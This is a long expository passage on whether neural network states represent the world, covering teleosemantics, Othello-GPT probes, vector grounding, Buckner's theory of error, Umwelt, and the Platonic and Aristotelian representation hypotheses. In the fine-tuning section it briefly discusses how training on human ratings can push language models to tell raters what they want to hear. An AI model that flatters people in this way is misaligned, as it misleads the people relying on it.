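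Board games are a better case, because a list of legal moves is never wrong about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein rely heavily on Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Probes on its activity could identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activity to correspond to a different position, the model's predicted moves changed as expected. In another test, they left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on those games. If a state for "black piece on F5" arose because it helped to predict legal moves, then it is arguably about the board, and it is wrong if it occurs when the square is empty.

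Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask more broadly whether the vectors in a language model can be about anything outside text, or whether any such meaning comes only from human readers. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

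They think that language models can meet the condition about information, since what people write depends partly on how the world is. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been in contact with it, because others have told them about it. A language model adds another link to this chain of testimony.

Training a network on pictures instead of text, or giving it a body, would not by itself ensure that its states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does from birth. In their example, a network is trained on recordings from millions of people to predict the next few seconds of a recording. It has far more information about the world than a model trained on text, but its task is still to continue a recording. Likewise, the picture-filing network's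 states might concern only patterns of pixels if its learning history did not select them for anything more.

The condition about function is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and a model succeeds or fails at this by a standard internal to text. An ultimate function is a further end that predicting tokens serves, such as describing the world correctly. In 2023 they found ultimate functions mainly in models further trained with human feedback. That is still their main argument in a recent Brains Blog post about the paper, but they also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games. The bull example shows why they are right to be tentative about other domains.

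### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, and some leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent usually changes a single network by calculating which way to move each weight, without selecting among rival versions of the horse unit. If functions come from selection among variants, training may not give features any functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider one part of this objection, that mutations are random while weight changes go in the direction of lower loss. They reply that the difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear goal and a contrast between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This answers the point about randomness but not the one about missing competitors. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a better answer, that on some leading theories,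 including Shea's, learning can give a state its function without any selection. The pigeon that learned to peck at a green light was also a single creature. Its pecking persisted because of its earlier results, and weights persist for a similar reason.

A more serious problem concerns the parts of a network. The loss measures the whole output, and how a change in one unit affects it depends on what all the others are doing. Suppose that unit A responds to horses and to cows at dusk, that unit B responds only to cows at dusk, and that the next layer computes its score for "horse" as

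$$\text{score} = a_A - a_B$$

A horse gives $1 - 0 = 1$ and a cow at dusk gives $1 - 1 = 0$. This network doesn't classify the cow as a horse, so unit A's response to the cow does no harm. In a network without unit B, the same response would be an error. So the training objective alone doesn't determine what unit A is for, and a researcher also needs to know how the rest of the network uses it.

Networks can also meet the same objective in quite different ways. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments with modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five is two. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a network trained on these sums learned to place the numbers on a circle and add by moving around it. Earlier in training, the same network had memorised the answers to all the training sums but did badly on new ones. Other researchers found networks that had learned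 a different algorithm. The objective was the same in every case, so we can't work out what a particular unit represents just from knowing that the network's function is to get sums right.

This weakens the strong case for teleosemantics, but it equally weakens the familiar argument that a language model can't represent the world because its training only teaches it to predict words. The goal of surviving and reproducing doesn't specify flies, yet frogs evolved to catch them. The teleosemanticist can accept that the objective supplies only the end, and that a part gets its function from how it actually contributed to that end. Identifying a part's function in a real network therefore requires finding the mechanism first, then asking which of its effects explain why the weights have the values they do.

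### The same weights without the history

In a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home and greets Davidson's friends by name. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so its states lack the functions that selection or learning provides. If content requires such functions, Swampman's states have no content, even when it greets a friend. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls the lack of content in a creature without selected functions "an arguably bad result".

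The same thing could in principle happen to a network. Suppose that a random number generator fills a file with weights that match those of the trained picture network in every digit. With a million weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$, but it is not impossible. The two networks would give the same answer to every picture, and every probe and intervention would have the same result on both. Only the trained one could be wrong about a cow at dusk. (An ordinary copy of a trained network is a different matter, since its weights are as they are because someone trained the original.)

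Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this. If lightning made a heart-shaped lump of tissue that didn't pump, it would not be a defective heart, because pumping was never its function. They can soften the result by adding, as Shea does, that content develops once feedback starts to shape the system.

If a feature's content depends on its training history, that content doesn't help predict what a network of this kind will do next, because the weights and input already determine that. It can explain how the network came to be organised as it is and which of its responses count as failures. A researcher who only wants to forecast behaviour can therefore ignore it, but one who wants to call a feature mistaken needs it, and may be unable to establish it if the developer has released the weights but not the training data.

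### When the objective changes

After a chatbot's language model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a different objective. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the method that was standard in 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank the answers by norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

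Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, because the truth of an answer depends on the world, fine-tuning for truthfulness gives a model the ultimate function of producing true statements, and that a false statement is then a failure by the model's own standard. In the bullfighting case, putting 70% on "red" was the best possible prediction before this fine-tuning but is an error afterwards, even if hardly any weights have changed.

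But the people who rank the answers may believe that red makes bulls angry. Training then favours "red", just as the horse labels would have favoured a mule. Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The dependence on raters is an obvious weak point in the proposed solution. One of the initial reasons for scepticism that Goldstein and Levinstein themselves list is that training pushes models to tell people what they want to hear.

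One can reply that raters sometimes check the facts, and that true answers then do well because they are true. This reply is more convincing for questions that raters can easily check. When raters go by what sounds right, the function that explains the model's answers might be only to please them.

Fine-tuning also raises the question of which part of a feature's history sets its standard of correctness. Suppose a feature became established because it tracked what most people write, but after fine-tuning, later layers use it to steer answers away from popular mistakes. It now contributes to telling the truth, although it responds to the same texts as before. Biology has similar cases, such as feathers, which probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. A natural rule is to go by the most recent training that maintained the feature. However, fine-tuning may leave many features almost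 untouched, and these would keep their old functions, so a single model could contain features with different standards of correctness. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise suggest that in systems that combine language models with memory and other tools, different components may acquire their content through different histories.

Appealing to the designers' intentions doesn't show that $v$ has a standard of correctness of the network's own. Mallory's lecture discussed the debate about how far intentions determine an artefact's function. Intentions may determine what a picture-filing network is for, but its designers had none about $v$, because they didn't know it would exist. Even if their intentions did determine what $v$ is for, the standard would be theirs rather than the network's own.

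### Errors that a system would correct

On a rival view, whether a state is mistaken depends on what happens after it. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and then shines a torch on it. If they confidently expected a horse, they find out that they were wrong. If they expected either a horse or a cow, with even odds, then "horse or cow at night" is a fair description of what their state meant, and they made no mistake. This test doesn't depend on ancestry or training history, so even a newly formed Swampman could fail it.

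Buckner (2021) develops this idea in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. He thinks theories like Dretske's cannot both give states determinate contents and leave realistic room for error. On his theory, the content of a representation in a given environment is the property that error-correcting learning would probably make it indicate better, if learning changed it at all. Because content depends on what the representation would come to indicate better, the representation can still make errors before that learning happens.

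For example, a hunter's dog might see a plastic decoy and enter the state it normally enters in response to ducks. From past experience, the dog expects quacking and feathers, but finds neither. The failed prediction leads it to give less weight to floating shapes and more to quacking. Over time, such changes tend to make the state respond more reliably to ducks, so the state meant "duck" all along and the response to the decoy was a mistake.

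Buckner argues that the system can detect the error without knowing what the representation will eventually track, because it checks for quacking and feathers, which simpler states already represent. On his view, the account is therefore not circular, even though the error seems to depend on a content that only later learning will determine. Nor does every change the system makes count as correct, because the content is what the representation would most probably track once revision settles. A single revision can miss that content, and a bad revision tends not to last because it produces more failed predictions.

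When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at a zoo, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her concept couldn't have come to mean only cats during an earlier period when she used it accurately. Buckner still says she was thinking of cats and was mistaken about the tiger, because she could be expected to learn the difference. Frogs, by contrast, may keep snapping at pellets no matter how often the pellets turn out not to be flies. If frogs really can't learn, Buckner denies that they have contents of this kind.

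The theory also makes predictions. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tested whether ravens represent that another bird can see them, or only where its eyes are pointing. The ravens first learned to spy on a food store through a peephole. Later, when they hid food while a peephole was open, they guarded it as if a competitor might be watching, although no other bird was in sight. A raven that represented only gaze direction would have had no gaze to respond to. Some sceptics remain unconvinced.

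The theory applies naturally to networks, and Buckner develops it using a network model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The model predicts its own next input and learns from the difference between the prediction and the actual input. But he assigns contents to whole animals, so applying the theory to a direction such as $v$ goes further than he does. If we apply it anyway, whether $v$ responded to the tagged car in error depends on what further training would contain. If it contained more car pictures from the same agency, the response to the tag would raise the loss and training would weaken it, so $v$ was coming to indicate horses and its response to the tagged car was an error. If every future tagged picture showed a horse, there would be no such pressure to weaken the response.

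The picture network also learns from labels that people supply, but Buckner's answer to the charge of circularity requires the system to find its own errors. He concedes that the charge would succeed if an outside authority told the system, at each step, whether the thing it represented was there. The label "horse" comes close to that. Language models fit the theory better, because the text itself shows whether a prediction was right. But this correction trains the model to predict text better. In the bullfighting case, the 70/30 prediction has nothing left to correct, yet it still gives the falsehood the higher probability.

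Many language models also stop learning when they go into use. If a story seems to be about a horse and the animal then moos, the model can change its predictions for the rest of the story. But its weights stay the same, so the same opening will mislead it in the next conversation. Bielecka and Miłkowski's related theory requires only that a system detect its errors, and a model that adjusts in this way might satisfy it. Buckner requires a disposition to make the error less likely in future. A model with fixed weights fails that test, as the frog does, unless someone trains it again.

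## Do systems with different needs represent the same world?

On most of the theories above, what a state represents depends partly on what the system needs or what its training rewarded. Two systems with different needs could therefore represent different things in the same scene. If capable systems all learn roughly the same distinctions, a human word such as "horse" has a good chance of matching a distinction that a network uses. But if distinctions depend on needs, a network might group cases in ways that nobody has had a reason to name.

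### Ticks and temperature receptors

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll made the classic case for such differences in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934). A female tick, which has no eyes, climbs onto a twig and waits for a mammal to pass. She drops when she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off. If she lands on hair, the contact makes her crawl about until she finds a warm, bare patch, and the warmth makes her bore in and suck. She will suck up any liquid at the right temperature, not only blood. Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the world as a given kind of creature can sense it and act on it. In the tick's Umwelt, a horse is only a smell, a surface to crawl over and a source of heat.

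The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* describes an organism's Umwelt as what it can detect and cares about, and adds that internal processing limits the Umwelt as well as the sense organs do. According to the essay, a lamprey can't think about types of objects because it has too few levels of processing to form the categories.

The tick that drops onto a horse is responding to a real chemical and warmth, so it hasn't made a mistake. The horse's rider responds to other facts about the same animal. Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, draws a more radical conclusion from the biology of the senses. She calls some senses "narcissistic" because their signals depend on the animal's own interests and don't seem to describe objective features of the world.

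Her main example is the sense of temperature. Parchment (2016), in *Closing the Representational Gap*, sets out three requirements that it fails. It is not reliable, because the same temperature can produce different signals. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water. It does not preserve structure, because its response does not keep increasing as the temperature rises. Cold receptors fire at similar rates at both ends of their range. It is also biased, because it does not treat all parts of the body alike. The head reacts more sharply to cold than the feet do, which suits an animal that has to protect its brain. The signal from the head is closer to a warning that the head is too cold than to a measurement in degrees.

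It doesn't follow that these signals are about nothing. Suppose, to simplify, that the signal from a patch of skin is

$$r = T - T_0$$

where $T$ is the present temperature and $T_0$ is the one the skin has got used to. One hand comes out of water at 40 degrees, the other out of water at 10, and both go into water at 25. The signals are −15 and +15. Both correctly indicate a change in the skin, and a later stage that also has access to $T_0$ can add it back and get 25 each time. The signals can be wrong as well. Menthol sets off cold receptors in skin that is no colder than before. So a defender of the ordinary view can accept the biology and say that temperature receptors detect facts about the animal's own skin, which happen to be the facts it needs.

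### Selecting facts and getting them right

These cases support the claim that creatures select different facts to represent. That doesn't imply that no creature's representations are truer than another's. A railway map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate, though each omits nearly everything the other shows. But a railway map that shows a station where there is none is wrong, however well it suits its owner.

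Donald Hoffman, a cognitive psychologist, defends a view closer to the strong claim. He compares space and physical objects, as people perceive them, to icons on a computer screen. A blue, rectangular icon helps a person use a file, although nothing in the computer's memory is blue or rectangular. He argues that natural selection favours useful perception over true perception, which it tends to eliminate.

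The evidence comes from evolutionary games, the first of which he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010. Simulated creatures compete for territories with varying amounts of resources. Some perceive the true amounts, while others perceive only a few categories that reflect how much a territory would benefit them. Perceiving more detail can take more energy. Creatures that gain more have more offspring, and under many conditions the ones that perceive the true amounts die out.

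A smaller game shows why. A creature chooses between two patches of ground. Each patch is equally likely to have any of four levels of salt, and the creature can see only two colours. Too little or too much salt harms the creature when it eats from a patch, but more salt is better when it stores meat there.

| Level of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from eating | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
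| Benefit from storing meat | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Colours that follow the amount | red | red | green | green |
| Colours that follow the benefit from eating | red | green | green | red |

Suppose that creatures only ever eat. Colours that follow the amount are useless, since red and green patches both give 5 on average. Colours that follow the benefit let a creature choose a patch worth 9 unless both are red, which happens a quarter of the time, so it gets

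$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 9 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 = 7$$

In 2021 Hoffman and his colleagues generalized the result with a theorem about payoffs chosen at random from all the possible ones. With $N$ possible perceptions, perception tuned to payoff beats perception tuned to truth with a probability of at least $(N-3)/(N-1)$, which is 0.78 for ten perceptions and 0.98 for a hundred. But payoffs in nature aren't random in this way, because similar amounts of a resource usually have similar effects.

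The result also depends on the creature having only one goal. If it stores meat instead of eating it, colours that follow the amount give it 7, and colours that follow the benefit from eating give it 5, the reverse of before. If it does both equally often, each scheme averages 6. A creature with four colours, one for each level, gets 7 at both tasks, so it does better unless the extra colours reduce that by more than 1. Berke and colleagues tested this idea with evolutionary simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). As they added independent goals, the difference between useful and true perception disappeared. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez similarly argues that Hoffman's result holds only for creatures that act on single cues. He argues that a creature that has to combine several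 sources of information to find out what is useful does best by first working out how things are.

Hoffman could reply that four colours need not resemble four amounts of salt. That is fair, but a representation can be accurate without resembling what it represents, just as the word "horse" doesn't resemble a horse. Even the two-colour creature is arguably not mistaken, because on a theory like Millikan's, its green would mean "good to eat from", and the patches it sees as green are good to eat from. Hoffman's argument may also undermine itself, because it relies on evolutionary theory, which people learned by looking at animals and fossils. Hoffman answers that he needs only the abstract logic of selection, but without some trust in observation, it is hard to say why that logic applies to us.

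### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If having many goals pushes creatures towards the truth, it might push neural networks towards the same representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, architectures and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Pictures and texts are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly represent the reality that produces them.

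Testing this requires a way to compare two networks. Their activations can't be compared directly, because unit 5 in one network has nothing to do with unit 5 in another, and the layers may differ in size. Researchers compare similarities instead. For a network that turns input $x_i$ into the vector $f(x_i)$, the similarity of two inputs is

$$K(i,j) = f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)$$

A table of these numbers, called a kernel, shows which inputs the network treats as alike. Researchers can compare a vision network with a language model by using captioned pictures, giving the pictures to the vision network and the captions to the language model.

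The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues rely on most, uses only part of the table. It takes the $k$ inputs most similar to input $i$ in each network and finds what share of them the two lists have in common:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|S_i^{\text{vision}} \cap S_i^{\text{language}}\big|$$

The score for the two networks is the average over all inputs. Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and $k = 2$.

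| Picture and caption | Two nearest in the vision network | Two nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | zebra, cow | cow, tractor | 0.5 |
| Zebra | horse, cow | horse, cow | 1 |
| Cow | horse, zebra | horse, tractor | 0.5 |
| Tractor | car, cow | cow, horse | 0.5 |
| Car | tractor, cow | tractor, cow | 1 |

The average score is 0.7. The vision network groups horses with zebras because they look alike, while the language model groups them with tractors because writers mention both when describing farms. Two unrelated networks would average 0.5 here, because each list contains two of the other four items, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

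Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places by measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours the models shared. Models that did well on a wide set of other visual tasks represented the photographs more similarly to one another than weaker models did. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, although it had not been trained on pictures.

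The highest agreement between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average. For a single pair of unrelated layers, about 0.1 of the ten would match. The agreement is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Why networks might converge

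They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, just as the creature that both ate and stored meat needed to tell all four salt levels apart. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, so large ones may settle on the same simple one among the many that fit the data.

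Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could come about in an idealized world. The world consists of events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together. For a common type of training, the best similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

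$$K(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose that horses are present 10% of the time, saddles 10% of the time, and both together 4% of the time. By chance they would coincide 1% of the time, so the value is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Because every event has one picture and one word, the pictures coincide as often as the words do. A network trained on the pictures and a network trained on the words would therefore both arrive at 1.39, and they would also agree on every other pair. In an experiment, Huh and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of pixels in photographs and the use of colour words in text led to roughly the same arrangement of colours, which was also close to the one people perceive.

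Real pictures and texts often contain different information. Nearly every picture of a horse shows its legs, but writers seldom mention them. Huh and colleagues point out that no description conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. They expect the amount of shared information to limit how far agreement can rise. In a preliminary test, they varied the length of captions and found that more detailed ones produced more agreement. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, draws the opposite lesson in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). He notes that the Wikipedia captions and pictures contain very similar information by design, while most of what people meet in the world is harder to translate between media. The experiment may therefore have measured agreement on the data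 where it was easiest to find.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a separate objection. It accepts that representations align across modalities but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It argues that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation. The idealized model partly answers this objection, since its networks converge on a definite table of similarities. But the table depends on how the world is divided into events and on how close together two events must be to count as occurring together, and a tick and a person might make those choices differently.

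### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out a related idea in 2021, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world's structure favours certain summaries of it, a wide range of minds will learn them, and many human concepts are among them.

The argument starts from how little information travels far. The air in a room consists of a huge number of molecules, but their exact positions make almost no predictable difference to anything outside. What matters there is captured by a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If $X$ is the detailed state of the air, $Y$ is something far away and $f(X)$ is the summary, then approximately

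$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Anyone who wants to predict distant things can use the summary and ignore the rest. Wentworth expects very different systems to do this because their memory and computation are limited.

In later work with David Lorell, he asks when two systems that make the same predictions must also share the hidden quantities they use to make them. Consider a thousand tosses of a biased coin. Once you know the bias, the first five hundred tosses don't help you predict the rest. You can also estimate the bias from either half alone, with a typical error of about two percentage points. When a quantity meets both conditions, at least approximately, another system with the same predictions will have the information to recover it. "Horse" might work in a similar way, since either a head or a hoof is enough to identify the animal, and knowing that it is a horse accounts for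 much of what the head and hoof have in common.

This proposal is more specific than general convergence because it identifies which distinctions systems should share. Whether it covers a given human concept is an empirical question. The argument also assumes that systems need to predict similar things at a distance. A tick on a twig predicts very little, and it only needs to detect butyric acid to respond to a horse.

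### What survives a test against chance

The evidence for convergence also depends on how the similarity scores behave when two networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two properties of larger networks can inflate the scores.

The first is width. Some scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole table of similarities, so they measure global agreement. In effect they add up the relations between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. In a limited sample, two unrelated units will hardly ever have a correlation of exactly zero, and the small chance correlations accumulate. For unrelated layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units, under simple assumptions, the expected total over $n$ inputs is

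$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

After the usual scaling, the chance level of CKA grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. The nearest-neighbour score is much less vulnerable to this effect because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they compare all pairs and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could score high, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

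Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order and mix up the captions, so that the picture of a horse might go with a caption about a bridge. They then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. After many shuffles, they find a threshold $\tau$ that chance alone would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

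$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For instance, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.14, so the lower raw score is better evidence of similarity.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores did not increase systematically with model size. Other global measures behaved similarly, but the nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Larger video models also showed weak global but clear local agreement with language models.

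Even after the correction, the networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only nearby items but also considers the distances between them, no agreement remained after the correction. In the invented example, both networks could list cow among the nearest neighbours of horse but disagree on how close the two are, or on how far animals are from vehicles.

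Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Both the Platonic hypothesis and a weaker one predict the local result, because networks that shared a whole arrangement would also share neighbours. The correction doesn't affect the main finding of Huh and colleagues, which used nearest neighbours. They had seen only a very weak trend with CKA, and thought it unimportant exactly how different two very dissimilar things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Still, a model of reality should include more than lists of neighbours, and nobody yet knows why networks converge on these lists but not on distances.

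### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, accept that networks and brains often form similar representations, but explain this differently. On their view, a system's representations are a compromise between constraints, including its senses, its surroundings, its goals and the energy it can use. A network has an Umwelt too, which its architecture, training data and objective determine. Systems have similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap, and there may be no single best representation that they all converge on.

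Today's networks share many constraints with people and with one another. People take the photographs, mostly of places where people live, and choose the categories that the networks learn. Even when researchers train networks without labels, they aim for representations useful for human tasks. A vision model and a language model may represent the world similarly because both learned from records of human life. Bosch and colleagues suggest that researchers have mistaken the similarity within one cluster of systems for a universal tendency.

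Animals under different constraints can represent the world very differently. Bees see ultraviolet light, which reveals patterns on flowers, but don't see red. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. These differences don't look like failed attempts at the same representation, since each helps the animal live as it does. More detail isn't always better. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain would have to be about ten times as large to process everything in view as finely as the centre of the gaze.

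They allow that some representations may be universal. Animals can detect solid obstacles by sight, touch, whiskers or echolocation, and nearly every moving animal needs to know about them. On their account, representations of obstacles are common because so many ways of life require them. A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that those ways of life require them because obstacles really exist, and both explanations could be correct.

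One of their examples of systematic differences, the difference between networks with different random starting weights, fits the hypothesis less well. Two such networks can have the same architecture, data and objective, so a difference in Umwelt can't easily explain why their representations differ, and some differences may be accidents of training.

Bosch and colleagues also prefer a pragmatist view of what representations are for. They say that the world models of a bat and a bee differ where their ways of life do, and that neither is more correct "in any absolute sense". On a modest reading, this means that the bat and the bee select different facts. The stronger claim that accuracy plays no part would need further argument. A bat that represents an open gap where there is a wall will fly into it, and an error about the wall explains the collision more naturally than a difference in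 point of view.

### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

The hypotheses agree about most of the existing evidence, so the useful cases are systems that learn from unfamiliar data for unfamiliar purposes.

| Hypothesis | What capable systems share | What it predicts for a capable system with non-human senses and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic | A statistical model of the world | It becomes more like today's networks as it improves, up to the limit set by shared information |
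| Aristotelian | Which items are near neighbours | Its neighbour lists come to agree with theirs, but its distances need not |
| Natural abstraction | Summaries of what matters at a distance | It learns many of the same summaries, including some that people have words for |
| Umwelt | Whatever their shared constraints favour | It falls into a different cluster, and greater ability doesn't remove the difference |

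A fair test of the Platonic hypothesis would give two groups of networks the same rich recordings and train them on two broad but very different sets of tasks. One group might name objects and answer people's questions about them, while the other finds nectar, avoids predators and returns to a hive. Researchers would then make the networks in both groups larger and see whether the corrected neighbour score between the groups keeps rising or levels off. Low agreement between ordinary vision models and networks trained on the echoes a bat hears, or on ultraviolet pictures taken from a bee's height, wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because those inputs contain different information from ordinary photographs. Low agreement with a network trained on one narrow task wouldn't refute it either, because Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks.

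Training several bee-like and several human-like networks would separate noise from real differences. If unshared representations are only imperfections, two bee-like networks should differ from each other about as much as either differs from a human-like network of equal ability. If the tasks shape the differences, the bee-like networks should resemble each other more than they resemble the human-like network, even when retrained from new starting weights.

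Bosch and colleagues warn that averaging over many ordinary scenes can hide differences between two systems, and that researchers can reveal these differences by choosing pictures on which the systems are likely to diverge. To test the natural abstraction hypothesis, researchers could train varied networks on a simulated gas, where the correct summaries are known in advance, and use probes and interventions to check whether each network relies on temperature.

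### Agreement does not settle content

Landau and Keren argue that the disjunction problem arises again for alignment scores, because the scores measure only how a network's activity varies with its input. Even perfect agreement between two networks would show only that they organize their inputs similarly, not what their states represent.

Suppose two picture-filing networks learn from the same agency's tagged photographs, and both place tagged cars near horses. Their neighbour lists could match exactly, giving a score of 1. The score would be the same whether their shared feature means "horse", which would make both wrong about the cars, or "tag", which would make both right. Two exact copies of a network always agree, however many mistakes the original makes. Language models trained on the same popular falsehood about bulls may likewise agree because they share a source.

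Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a much weaker claim than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They take Gröger and colleagues' results as a practical illustration of their worry, since larger models had looked more aligned partly because they had more chances for accidental correlation. They also describe the remaining agreement as "task-relevant", but the experiment measured only which Wikipedia items are close together, not whether a network uses that closeness for a task.

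Landau and Keren recommend studying representations as a model uses them. This would require identifying which parts of the model carry content, how those parts contribute to success and failure at a task, and what they cause elsewhere in the model. They also question whether it makes sense to assign content without reference to a task. If it doesn't, comparing two networks would require examining what each does with its "horse" direction as well as which pictures each places near a horse.

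## Where do networks draw distinctions that people do not, and are these mistakes?

An alignment score measures how much two systems agree overall, but it doesn't show which distinctions they share. To find out, researchers gave people and networks the same task and compared the groupings behind their answers one by one.

### Similar choices on different grounds

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used an odd-one-out task. A person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The researchers took 4.7 million such choices, covering 1,854 objects, from an existing collection. They then worked out what VGG-16 would choose. This is an image network that had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. For each pair of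 pictures $i$ and $j$ in a set of three, they computed

$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

where $z_i$ is the network's activity for picture $i$ in the layer just before the output. The pair with the highest value counted as belonging together, which left the third picture as the odd one out.

A statistical model derived dimensions such as "food" or "round" from each set of choices, 68 from the human choices and 70 from the network's. Every object has a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and objects with high weights on the same dimensions are similar. Two raters, who didn't know which set of choices a dimension came from, judged whether it concerned what a thing is or how it looks. Most of the human dimensions concerned what a thing is, while many of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two.

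The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. When the researchers matched each human dimension with its closest counterpart in the network, the pairs correlated at up to 0.80. Even well-matched dimensions could differ in meaning. One human dimension covered animals consistently, but its network counterpart was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some cages, mesh and natural objects.

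The researchers had already mapped which parts of a picture mattered to the network's dimensions, generated pictures that scored as high as possible on them, and changed colours, shapes and backgrounds. These standard checks largely supported the labels that people had given the dimensions. Only the direct comparison made the mismatch clear, perhaps because a gallery of high scorers leaves out the animals that score low.

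People and the network also often made the same choice for different reasons. For example, both might pair a horse with a cow and leave out a fire engine, but people would do so because the horse and cow are animals, and the network because they are brown.

The contrast may be partly due to the task. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might recognise objects mainly by their visual properties. If so, the human preference for meaning would apply to similarity judgements rather than to vision as a whole. The preference for appearance also varied between networks, and was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

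### Birds without typical birds

Language models learn from human words, so their groupings might follow human categories more closely. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from three 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

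The researchers took the vectors for these items from more than 40 language models and sorted them with k-means, a procedure that divides vectors into a chosen number of tight clusters. They compared the clusters with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical groupings. Each model's best layer scored about 0.55 on average. Model size had little effect on the score. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec also came close to the modern models.

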